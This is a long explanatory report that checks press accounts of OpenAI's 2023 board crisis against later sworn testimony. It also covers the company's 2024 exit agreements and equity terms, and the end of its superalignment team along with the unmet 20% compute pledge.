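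Sutskever's deposition later showed why both versions seemed plausible. Murati had supplied most of the evidence in the document he gave the directors, but Sutskever sent it himself and was not certain that she had seen the final version. The newspaper was right about her importance, and her account of who approached whom may also be accurate, but her reply left out how much evidence she had given Sutskever.

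### The WilmerHale review

The day after that article, OpenAI announced the results of its own inquiry. The new board had assigned it to a special committee of Taylor and Summers, who hired the law firm WilmerHale. OpenAI said the firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale found that the firing resulted from a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm also concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

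This finding is narrower than many people took it to be. A board can have good reasons to dismiss a chief executive without being obliged to do so. OpenAI also didn't say whether the firm thought Altman had been candid, and a lack of candor was the only charge the directors had made.

OpenAI has published no written report by WilmerHale, and critics question whether the firm ever wrote one. In The Economist in May 2024, Toner and McCauley complained that OpenAI had given few specifics to justify the review's conclusion and had not shared a report with employees, the press or the public. Taylor and Summers answered in the same magazine, pointing to the number of interviews and documents. They said that both women had contributed amply to the review, and that the review had rejected the idea that any safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman.

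That reasonably answers a charge of carelessness, but it doesn't address the complaint about secrecy. Without the underlying findings, outsiders can't tell whether the lawyers disbelieved the allegations or believed them and thought them insufficient. Sutskever testified that investigators had interviewed him and that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers, but that he had been too far removed from the process to judge it.

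### Two books in 2025

Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal published the most detailed account of the evidence on 28 March 2025, in an extract from *The Optimist*, her biography of Altman. She reported that Sutskever had used self-deleting emails to send the outside directors long documents listing Altman's alleged lies, and that much of the supporting evidence was screenshots from Murati. In one episode, Altman told Murati that the legal department had cleared GPT-4 Turbo to skip review by a safety board. When she checked with the company's top lawyer, he said he had given no such clearance.

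OpenAI's lawyer read two sentences from the article aloud at Sutskever's deposition, so his testimony is an unusually direct check on the reporting. Hagey had written that Sutskever was waiting for the board's membership to change so that Altman could be replaced. Sutskever agreed, saying he had needed a majority that was "not obviously friendly with Sam". She had also written that he expected employees to cheer the firing, but he said he had expected no strong feelings either way.

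He had not spoken to Hagey and did not know who had. She had to reconstruct his thoughts from what other people told her. She was right about his strategy, which he had presumably discussed with allies, but wrong about an expectation that he may never have expressed to anyone. Even in very careful books, accounts of what people privately thought deserve less trust than accounts of what they did.

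Hao's *Empire of AI*, published in May 2025, also traced the firing to the doubts of Sutskever and Murati. It reported that Sutskever had said Altman should not have his "finger on the button" for AGI. Sutskever similarly testified at trial that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

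Concern about safety seems to have played some part in Altman's firing, though the directors apparently did not act over a particular product or the speed of research. Sutskever thought that dishonest management was itself dangerous in a company trying to build AGI. The early reporters who wrote about a struggle over safety had noticed a real worry, but they presented it as a dispute between two schools of thought.

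### What Sutskever had not checked

Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath in San Francisco on 1 October 2025. He said he had written a 52-page memo because the outside directors, most likely D'Angelo, had asked whether he had screenshots. The memo opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever believed the board should dismiss Altman. He did not send Altman a copy because he feared Altman would find a way to make the discussions with the directors "disappear".

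Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer, he acknowledged that he had verified few of the claims she raised:

- He wrote that the start-up incubator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him so after a conversation with Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap.
- He wrote that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman. This also came from Murati, and he did not ask Brockman.
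- He described the episode over GPT-4 Turbo from Murati's screenshots. He had not spoken to Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion was at issue, and he did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board in the end.
- He accused Altman of setting Murati against Daniela Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. His source was Murati.
- He accused Altman of retaliating subtly against Murati for her criticism. He had not spoken to Diane Yoon, a colleague who had attended meetings between the two.

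Asked why he had not contacted these people, he said it hadn't occurred to him. He had fully believed Murati. His memo did suggest that the directors talk to several other employees, but he didn't know whether they had.

The memo still has some value as evidence. A genuine screenshot of a message from Altman is evidence of what Altman wrote, whoever supplied it. Sutskever also had some first-hand evidence. He said Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. When the lawyer asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no, but that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

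Still, the document fell well short of a careful editor's standard for a newspaper investigation. Much of it relied on one person, whom it also described as having been wronged. Sutskever himself thought the process had been rushed because the board was inexperienced.

The outside directors had evidence of their own. Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch on social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). She had said the same in a 2024 podcast interview. Shivon Zilis, who was a director at the time of the launch, gave similar testimony. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) quotes her as saying that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release without any communication. Zilis works for another of Musk's companies and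 is the mother of four of his children, so her testimony in his lawsuit would carry little weight if Toner's didn't support it.

### The New Yorker investigation

On 6 April 2026, three weeks before the trial of Musk's suit, The New Yorker published the longest investigation, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man*, a Daring Fireball commentary that quotes the article at length, puts it at more than 16,000 words and cites Farrow as saying the work took over a year and a half. Altman gave numerous interviews for the article.

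The New Yorker article covered much more than the five days of the board crisis. Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026), in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*, discussed possible fraud, safety at OpenAI and Altman's dealings in the Gulf states. The article's account of the firing drew on Sutskever's memo and a second set of documents by Dario Amodei. The two reporters called the collected material "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", in a passage quoted in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026).

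Amodei's notes add more than Sutskever's memo does. Sutskever's testimony about his memo was already public, so the memo's appearance in The New Yorker confirmed nothing new. Amodei left OpenAI in 2020, so complaints he recorded while working there would show that the distrust was older than ChatGPT and did not start with Murati. He now runs Anthropic, a competitor, which matters when weighing his judgement of Altman, but less so for notes he wrote before Anthropic existed.

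Farrow and Marantz also reported on Altman's departure from Y Combinator, which he ran until 2019. Elizabeth Dwoskin and Nitasha Tiku of The Washington Post had reported during the crisis that his mentor there asked him to leave. The New Yorker reported that several partners complained in 2018 to Paul Graham, who co-founded the incubator, and that Graham privately told colleagues that "Sam had been lying to us all the time". Its sources were several of the incubator's founders and partners, and documents from the period.

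Graham publicly rejected this account, writing that nobody had removed Altman. He said that he and his wife, Jessica Livingston, had asked Altman to choose between Y Combinator and OpenAI once Altman was going to run OpenAI full time, and that they would have been happy for him to stay at Y Combinator. Graham did recall a partner telling him that some partners were unhappy. Altman had said they were all happy, so Graham replied that Altman was "either out of touch or lying to us".

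Graham may have conceded more than he intended in that reply, because he confirmed that he had raised the possibility of lying with a colleague. But he also gave the remark a much narrower meaning. Altman has said in depositions that Y Combinator never fired him. Sutskever's memo doesn't help settle the matter, because he heard the story third-hand. The fairest conclusion is that some partners wanted Altman gone, but that Graham, who has the most authority to say why Altman left, says this wasn't the reason.

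John Gruber, who writes Daring Fireball, admired the investigation and came away doubting Altman's integrity, but he found no "smoking gun" in it on whether Altman is generally honest. Many similar complaints can justify distrust even if they don't prove any particular lie.

### What the witnesses said at trial

The jury heard recorded testimony from Murati on 6 May 2026. Khaleej Times reported that she said her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", and that he was at times deceptive with her. She also said that she had wanted him to remain chief executive, and that she had pressed the directors to justify the firing because she feared the company would fall apart.

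Her testimony also filled a gap in Sutskever's memo. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, Murati said that Altman had wrongly told her that the legal team had cleared a model to bypass the internal safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no". This appears to be the GPT-4 Turbo episode, which Hagey had reported a year earlier and Sutskever had never checked. Murati's account is firsthand and sworn, but it doesn't rule out that Altman had misunderstood his lawyers.

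Altman took the stand on 12 May. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that he was first asked on cross-examination whether he was completely trustworthy, and replied, "I believe so." He agreed that he had heard people call him a liar. In Wang's report, he described "misunderstandings" with the board and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board."

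His answer and the directors' accusation can both be true. The directors had said that he was not consistently candid, and a chief executive can fail to tell his board important things without intending to deceive anyone. Showing a lack of candour only requires establishing what the directors needed to know and when he told them, but showing deceit requires evidence of his intent. On that question, the jury had his word against the impressions of people who had worked with him.

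Those people had their own interests. Murati and Sutskever each run a competing start-up. But Sutskever also told the court that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, and he had said in his deposition that OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. His criticism of the chief executive is more credible because it ran against his financial interest.

Journalists sometimes disagreed even about what witnesses had said in open court. Bloomberg wrote that Murati had described Musk as "creating chaos" among executives, whereas Khaleej Times wrote that she meant Altman. Murati joined OpenAI in 2018, after Musk had left the board, so Bloomberg almost certainly named the wrong man. Reuters reported that Sutskever had spent about a year gathering evidence against Altman. Wang reported that he had gathered it for months, and Bloomberg that he had thought about his concerns for about a year. Sutskever's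 deposition fits the milder versions, because he said in it that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year but had collected the screenshots after the directors asked for them.

### The claims against the sworn evidence

| Claim | Who reported it, and when | Sworn evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A letter about Q* helped to cause the firing | Reuters, November 2023 | Toner named honesty, candour and resistance to oversight | Unsupported |
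| The firing came from a split over AI safety | Several newspapers, November 2023 | Sutskever linked Altman's conduct to safe AGI; Toner described no dispute between schools of thought | Partly right |
| Sutskever and others discussed removing Toner | The New York Times, November 2023 | Sutskever said he discussed it with Altman and once supported it | Confirmed |
| Complaints from senior employees were a major factor | The Washington Post, December 2023 | Toner said the decision began with Sutskever's concerns | Confirmed |
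| Murati took her concerns to the board | The New York Times, March 2024 | Sutskever sent the memo, with most of its screenshots from her | Right about her importance, unproven on who approached whom |
| Sutskever was waiting for a board that would replace Altman | Hagey, March 2025 | Sutskever agreed | Confirmed |
| Sutskever expected employees to cheer | Hagey, March 2025 | He expected no strong feelings | Contradicted |
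| Altman misinformed Murati about a safety review | Hagey, March 2025 | Murati said he was not telling the truth | Supported by one direct witness |
| Y Combinator pushed Altman out | The Washington Post, November 2023; The New Yorker, April 2026 | Altman denied it; Sutskever had it third-hand | Unresolved |
| Altman deceived the board | The directors' complaint, pursued in most later accounts | Toner and Sutskever described dishonesty; Altman denied any intent to deceive | Strong evidence of poor candour, intent unresolved |

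The errors in the table are mostly about causes and private expectations. When reporters described a meeting, a document or a conversation, the testimony has tended to confirm their accounts.

### What reporters found late or missed

Reuters and other outlets reported during the crisis that OpenAI's board had approached Dario Amodei about merging with Anthropic and about becoming OpenAI's CEO. Sutskever's trial testimony later added that the directors had held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, on the weekend after the firing. He said Anthropic was excited by the idea but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended very quickly.

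Sutskever opposed the merger but remembered the other directors as much more open to it, with Toner the most supportive. He did not know whether she had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her, so his testimony neither confirms nor corrects the earlier reports on that point. AIChief's *OpenAI Board Eyed Anthropic Merger During "The Blip"*, a brief summary of a report in The Verge, quotes Toner as calling Amodei's appointment "an option worth considering" among difficult ones. She sounds less supportive there than in Sutskever's description, though the two accounts are compatible.

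For sixteen months the public did not know that a 52-page memo making the case against Altman lay behind the board's one-sentence explanation, or that Murati had supplied most of the memo's screenshots. Knowing this would have changed how people understood the crisis. In November 2023 many observers concluded from the board's silence that it had nothing to show, when it had decided not to publish the memo.

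Reporters took about two years to learn how little checking had gone into Sutskever's memo, and they probably couldn't have learned it much earlier. Anyone who leaked the memo to damage Altman had no reason to point out its weaknesses, and Altman's defenders could hardly criticise a document they hadn't seen. Hagey and Hao had good sources, but neither could compel Sutskever to answer questions. The lack of checking came out only when a lawyer for OpenAI, who had the memo, questioned him under oath about each claim.

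At least one document, a similar memo that Sutskever wrote about Brockman and sent to the board, is still missing. At the deposition, Musk's lawyers complained that they had not received it, and Sutskever's lawyer replied that they had never asked for it.

### How the lawsuit ended

In his suit, Musk accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust by turning a nonprofit into a business and profiting from it, and he wanted the court to remove both men. The suit was not about whether Altman had been candid with his directors, but Musk's lawyers used the firing to attack Altman's credibility.

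On 18 May 2026, the jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The finding did not bind Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, but she said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's lawyer called the suit a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor.

The jury could reach its verdict without forming any view of Altman's firing in November 2023. It had to decide whether the harm that Musk alleged occurred before the legal cut-offs for the three claims, which were August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The firing came more than a year after the latest of those dates. The jury made no finding on whether Altman had misled the board, and it could have returned the same verdict even if it had believed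 all of Toner's testimony.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. His company xAI was already pursuing an appeal there in the summer of 2026, but in a separate case about trade secrets. The judges in Musk's own appeal would review whether he sued in time, so even a win for him would not settle whether Altman was candid in 2023.

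## What did the 2024 reports on OpenAI's exit agreements show, and what did the company do?

The facts about OpenAI's exit agreements are much less disputed than those about the board crisis, because the contracts became public within days. Departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI apologised, dropped the requirement and told former staff that it would not hold most of them to the promise. The main remaining dispute is over how much Altman had known.

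### How the contracts worked

In the week the superalignment team's two leaders resigned, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) explained why so few former employees spoke openly about the company. Piper had seen an exit agreement that forbade them to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives. Anyone who refused to sign it, or signed and later broke it, could lose all their vested equity. Five days later, on 22 May 2024, Vox published her second report along with the main documents.

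OpenAI employees held their equity as units in a holding company governed by the *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023). A quarter of a grant normally vested after one year, and the rest vested monthly over the next three years. Employees who left had 60 days to sign a "general release of claims", or the company would cancel their units, including the vested ones.

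A general release is normally a promise not to sue over past events. An employee who read the rules on joining could reasonably have expected to sign nothing more than that. But the rules also let the company decide what the release would look like, within a few limits, and OpenAI added a great deal to it. The version that OpenAI (2024) gave to a departing employee included these terms:

- **Criticism.** The employee could not make disparaging or derogatory statements "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation" to anyone. The clause also protected the company's directors, officers and investors. It had no end date and no exception for true statements.
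- **Secrecy.** The employee had to keep the agreement's terms confidential "now and forever", except from a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and immediate family.
- **Penalty.** If OpenAI proved a breach, it could take back the equity and recover its legal costs.
- **Disputes.** Most disputes would go to an arbitrator in San Francisco, and the employee gave up the right to a judge or jury.
- **Deadline.** The offer lapsed unless the employee signed within seven days.

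The contract still let former employees give information to government agencies and obey court orders, although they waived any money they might win through an agency's case. Piper wrote that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would violate it. The published clause covers only the "terms", so former employees might have been free to say that a contract existed, though few would have risked their equity on that distinction.

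In a contract, each side normally gives the other something, which lawyers call consideration. OpenAI's departing employees received only permission to keep their vested units in return for signing. Companies that want a departing employee's silence more commonly offer extra severance pay, and an employee who declines loses only that extra pay.

It is doubtful whether a court would have enforced the threat. OpenAI could have argued that the units were conditional from the start, since the equity rules required a release. A former employee could have replied that agreeing to drop legal claims is very different from agreeing to lifelong silence. Testing the question in court would have required someone to risk their equity.

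OpenAI also gave departing employees little time to get advice. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days, even though the equity rules allowed 60. One employee asked for two more weeks, and a company representative replied that refusing to sign "could impact your equity" and that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book". Piper consulted four employment law experts. One of them, the California lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

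Most former employees signed. After one man declined and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his units and told him instead that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. The holding company's rules let its manager, an OpenAI company, decide who could sell, when and at what price. OpenAI could therefore make his equity nearly worthless to him without cancelling it, and still truthfully say that it had never taken anyone's equity away.

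Piper also reported that OpenAI could, at its sole discretion, cut to zero the equity of anyone it dismissed. The relevant clause in the Aestas agreement was somewhat narrower, applying to people whom the company removed as members for certain reasons. One of those reasons was a good-faith judgement that keeping them would be "materially adverse" to its interests, which a company might well conclude about a prominent critic.

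### One employee's choice

We can use these terms to work through the choice facing the invented engineer who resigns with $2 million in vested equity and $50,000 in the bank. All amounts and probabilities here are illustrative. Suppose her original grant is now worth $3.2 million and she leaves after two and a half years. A quarter of the grant vested on her first anniversary, and half of the remaining three-quarters has vested since, for a total of 62.5%, or $2 million. She loses the other $1.2 million whatever she decides.

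If she signs within the week, she keeps equity worth $2 million on paper and can hope to sell it at the next tender offer. In return, she agrees never to publicly criticise OpenAI in a way that might harm its reputation. If she did, the equity would be at risk again.

If she refuses, the contract leaves her with nothing after 60 days. She may doubt that OpenAI would go that far or that a court would allow it, so she might put the chance of losing everything at one in ten. Her expected loss would then be $200,000, four times her savings, before legal fees. Refusing makes sense only if she values her freedom to speak more than that.

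OpenAI might instead let her keep the units but bar her from selling them. CNBC (2024) reported that the company had held three tender rounds between mid-2021 and March 2024, so a colleague who signed could expect a chance to sell about once a year. If barred, she would have to wait for a stock market listing, without knowing when it would come or what her units would be worth.

The secrecy clause makes the decision harder because colleagues who signed before her can't tell her what they agreed to. She also might not hear about anyone who refused to sign and kept their equity.

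### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, left in 2024 without signing the exit agreement. He wrote that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. On LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who work on AI safety, the user simeon_c proposed compensating him and asked what he had given up.

Kokotajlo answered that the equity was hard to value but had probably been about 85% of his family's net worth. He later clarified that the total included the equity, so the family had about $15 left for every $85 it gave up. He wanted to remain free to criticise OpenAI, although he wasn't sure what he would want to say and was "a bit scared of media attention". He also wasn't sure the sacrifice had been worth it.

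After refusing the exit agreement, he was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted on joining, so he couldn't discuss everything he knew. Those obligations protected the company's information, and the exit agreement would also have restricted the opinions he could express.

Another participant in the discussion, though well informed, assumed that Kokotajlo must mean unvested equity, which people usually lose when they quit. The participant later corrected this and called OpenAI's terms "unusually brutal".

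Piper reported that Kokotajlo had to surrender his equity, while OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's. Both statements could be accurate, because Kokotajlo resigned understanding that he would lose his equity if he refused to sign the exit agreement, and the company may not yet have cancelled it. OpenAI's later promise applied to people who had not signed, so its wording covered him too.

### What Altman knew

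On 18 May 2024, Altman wrote on X that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity and that OpenAI had never used it. He said he was embarrassed and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

The documents that Vox published four days later made these statements harder to accept. Altman had signed the Aestas agreement, which contained both the 60-day rule and the company's power over tender offers, on 10 April 2023. His name appears three times on the signature page, once for the company that managed Aestas and twice for Aestas's members, on whose behalf the managing company was entitled to sign.

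Altman signed the agreement on the company's behalf and is responsible for it, but his signature doesn't show that he had read the 60-day clause on page 51 or that he remembered it a year later. Chief executives sign many long documents that their lawyers have prepared. But this agreement governed a large part of his employees' pay, and cancelling vested equity is unusual enough that a lawyer might be expected to point it out.

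Whether his signature contradicts his statement also depends on what he meant by "this". The clause he signed required a general release, so he could have read it closely without learning that the release contained a lifelong ban on criticism. But he would have learned that OpenAI could cancel vested equity, which is what he apologized for. If he meant only that he hadn't known staff were using the clause to threaten people, the signature doesn't contradict him. Piper understood him to be denying that he knew of the provision at all, which is the more natural reading. OpenAI did not answer when Piper asked whether his statement contradicted the documents.

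The evidence about Kwon is stronger. As general counsel, he had signed the letter requiring a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". The letter was short and stated this requirement in one plain sentence, which a company's top lawyer could hardly have misunderstood. The exit agreement went out under the name of Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer.

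Some news outlets claimed more than the documents support. Gizmodo wrote that they "suggest Altman did know", while Business Insider more cautiously reported that Vox's story questioned his denial. In April 2025, Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, made a harsher accusation in a declaration filed in Musk's lawsuit, calling Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about his knowledge of the company's practices and his part in them (Fortune, 2025). Markov was at OpenAI and could judge how Altman's explanations sounded to staff, but he now works for Anthropic, and his opinion of Altman's character doesn't show what Altman had read. An email in which a lawyer explained the clause to Altman would be much better evidence.

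### What OpenAI did, by date

The company's concessions grew over about five weeks:

- **17 May 2024.** After Piper's first report appeared, a spokesperson told her that OpenAI had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to the company told her that this was a change of policy. Asked about that, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."
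- **18 May.** Altman apologised and repeated the promise. He said the company had been rewriting its exit papers for about a month, and he invited former employees who were worried about an old agreement to contact him.
- **22 May.** OpenAI told Vox that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". It also apologised for only now changing the language.
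- **23 May.** The company sent former employees a memo, which CNBC saw. It promised not to cancel vested units, whether or not the person had signed, and not to enforce clauses against criticising the company or recruiting its staff.
- **Mid-June.** OpenAI changed its rules on tender offers.

Piper's reporting probably changed the outcome for people who had already left OpenAI. The company issued a general release only after she published the documents, and there is no sign that it had previously offered to release people who signed in earlier years. Altman's first apology still required former employees to contact him individually. He may well have been right that the company was already rewriting the exit papers, but that spring a representative was still telling a departing employee to sign within seven days.

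The exception applied to agreements in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the departing person. People need bargaining power to get such a promise, so those most likely to have one are senior people, who also tend to know the most. Piper later said she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received the memo, apart from people with mutual agreements. She included Sutskever in that group and thought Anthropic's leaders probably belonged to it too.

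Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have checked the memo against a full list of former employees. Piper's knowledge is good evidence that the release was broad, but people who never heard from the company may not have contacted her either. The memo was also a promise by OpenAI, not a new contract signed by both sides. Still, OpenAI would have had difficulty suing a critic after telling them in writing that it wouldn't enforce the clause.

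### Who could sell shares

The promises OpenAI made in May did not remove its power over tender offers. Piper wrote that OpenAI should also commit to letting people sell whether or not they had signed a document or criticised the company. A spokesperson told her only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that OpenAI didn't expect this to change.

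That answer left out much of what CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) reported from internal documents. Former employees usually sold their shares months after current staff and had faced lower sales limits in at least two rounds. OpenAI had also excluded people who worked for competitors from its official tender offers. They may have been able to sell some other way at the same price, in which case the spokesperson's statement was accurate but misleading.

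| Rule | Before the change in June 2024 | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Most that one person could sell | $2 million for former staff and $10 million for current staff, in at least two rounds | The same limit for both |
| Former staff at competitors | Excluded from official tender offers | Treated like other former staff |
| Forced buyouts | OpenAI could buy out former staff at fair market value whenever it chose | OpenAI promised not to enforce this |
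| More shares on offer than buyers want | Not reported | Current staff come first |
| Donations of equity to charity | Former staff could miss out | Not addressed |

The buyout rule in the table could have cost former employees money even at a fair price, because OpenAI's value was rising quickly and a forced sale would have ended their share in any further gains. The exit letter automatically made a departing employee a "Withdrawn Member", and the Aestas agreement allowed OpenAI to buy out anyone with that status.

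The new rules covered the most important complaint, but CNBC described a change of policy, while OpenAI's control over tender offers came from a clause in a contract. A company can reverse a policy more easily than it can alter a contract. The rule for oversubscribed offers also gave current staff a lasting advantage. If current and former staff wanted to sell $3 billion of shares and investors would buy only $2 billion, former staff would have their sales cut first.

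OpenAI seems to have followed the new policy. Fortune (2024) reported that the company had loosened its rules for a tender offer that December, and that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, three leaders of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, might be able to sell any OpenAI shares they owned. Under the previous rules, OpenAI would have controlled whether they could sell.

Former employees took part again in October 2025, when units sold for about $430 each, according to The Verge. Smalera (2026) reports in *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* that more than 600 current and former employees sold shares, and that about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each. Augment, a company with a commercial interest in private shares, published the article on its website. The article doesn't separate current from former staff, so it can't show whether former employees had an equal chance to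 sell or whether OpenAI turned away any critics.

The exit agreement is harder to follow after 2024. OpenAI said it would take non-disparagement clauses out of its standard papers, but it did not promise never to negotiate one with an individual or say it would stop asking for a general release. Shareholders' rights may also have changed in October 2025, when the company converted everyone's holdings into ordinary stock. The share sales of 2024 and 2025 are good evidence that former employees could sell, but not of what people who left in 2025 or 2026 had to sign.

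### Anthropic's agreements

Anthropic also used non-disparagement clauses. In the summer of 2024, after a LessWrong user alleged that the company had asked some employees to sign secret ones, co-founder Sam McCandlish replied on the forum. He said that Anthropic had included such clauses by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. It had begun removing them in June. He added that people who had signed were free to say so, that some earlier agreements had been unclear about this, and that Anthropic would not enforce the clauses against anyone who raised safety concerns.

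McCandlish said Anthropic had never tied the clauses to vested equity. If so, refusing cost far less than it did at OpenAI, because employees would give up severance pay rather than equity they had already earned. But a person who accepted the clause could be just as unable to criticise the company. His account also came from the company, whereas OpenAI's terms appear in its contracts.

The admission seems to have attracted very little press attention, and no comparable newspaper investigation followed. The threat was smaller than OpenAI's, and McCandlish announced the remedy along with the problem, so there was less of a story for reporters to pursue. Anthropic was also much less prominent at the time. Nobody has obtained enough of its old agreements to check how common the clauses were.

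### Why the investigation worked

Piper had hundreds of pages of documents and could publish the important ones, so OpenAI could dispute what its executives had known but could hardly deny what its contract required. She kept reading after she had a story, and one former employee's second agreement led her to the holding company's rules, which OpenAI had cited as the source of its authority. She found Altman's signatures at the end of those rules.

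Readers could also see, without knowing anything about AI, why a company shouldn't threaten to take back pay that people had already earned. Current employees had a particular reason to care, because most of them would eventually leave and face the same exit agreements. Piper's sources described a "firestorm" inside the company, and OpenAI badly needed those employees to stay.

OpenAI could fix the problem with its exit agreements on its own. If it had never cancelled anyone's equity, promising not to do so cost it no cash, and it could release former staff by sending them a memo. The 2023 complaints about Altman's candour could not be resolved this way. No contract could settle whether he had been honest with the board, and the directors' only remedy, dismissing him, had already failed.

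## What did reporting on safety staff departures establish?

OpenAI lost the two leaders of its superalignment team in the same week that Vox revealed its exit agreements. Reporters then found that the team had received far less computing power than OpenAI had appeared to promise it. By one former employee's count, nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on long-term AI risks had left by August 2024. The departures alone are weak evidence for the much larger claim, made by some commentators, that the company no longer took safety seriously.

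### The end of the superalignment team

Sutskever announced in mid-May 2024 that he was leaving. Leike resigned within days and explained why in a series of posts on X on 17 May. Besides his remark about "shiny products", he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Goldman (2024) reported that he ended by appealing to his remaining colleagues to change the company's culture. Bloomberg reported the same day that OpenAI had dissolved the team.

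OpenAI moved the roughly 25 people still on its Superalignment team to other groups, according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). Kahn's sources said that Sutskever had not helped direct the team since the board crisis six months earlier. His formal exit therefore changed little in the team's daily work, but Leike's mattered more because he had been running it.

Altman and Brockman thanked Leike on X and said they wanted rigorous testing of the models OpenAI was developing. Kahn understood them to be putting much less weight on theoretical work about controlling future models. So the two sides disagreed partly about which research makes AI safe. A company that moves researchers from theory to testing hasn't necessarily cut its safety work, though it may be neglecting the problem that Leike's team existed to solve.

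### The promise of computing power

Leike's complaint about computing power ("compute") is the easiest part of his criticism to check, because OpenAI had made a public pledge. In *Introducing Superalignment*, published on 5 July 2023, the company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people. Leike wrote at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reported.

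The pledge was vaguer than it sounded. It covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not a fifth of the much larger amount the company would own later. OpenAI also left the recipient unclear, calling the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expecting many other teams to contribute. Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, wrote that the company had pledged the 20% to the team itself, which goes further than the wording. The mistake is easy to make because the announcement's opening lines introduced the team and the computing power together.

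The schedule was unclear too. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%, and described three possible interpretations. The table applies each to an invented company that had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023.

| Reading of the pledge | Chips for safety research in each of the first three years | Chips in the fourth year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20,000 | 20,000 |
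| 5% every year, adding up to 20% | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 1% or 2% at first, with the bulk at the end | 1,000 to 2,000 | 14,000 to 17,000 |

About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The company set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity in between. Leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions.

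Five of the sources said the shortage of computing power grew worse after the board crisis, when the team lost Sutskever's influence inside the company. Another said it had existed from the beginning. This disagreement matters for judging OpenAI's motives. A shortage that began after November 2023 could have been a side effect of a power struggle, while one that existed from the start could mean OpenAI never planned to provide as much computing power as people expected.

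In April 2026, The New Yorker put the team's share at about 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. This agrees with Kahn's account, but the team was so small that the two investigations may have relied on some of the same people.

Whether 1% to 2% broke the pledge depends on what it was a percentage of. If it was a share of the compute secured by July 2023, the team got far too little under the first two readings in the table and was on course only under the third. If it was a share of OpenAI's total in 2024, the team could have been getting more. For example, if OpenAI's compute had tripled since July 2023, the team's share would have equaled 3% to 6% of the July 2023 amount, which is roughly what the second reading requires.

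Kahn's headline, that OpenAI "never delivered", is therefore accurate about the team, which lasted only ten months, but slightly too strong about the pledge, which covers four years and runs until July 2027. Still, few people who heard OpenAI promise a fifth of its compute would have expected it to turn down repeated requests in the first year and then close the team.

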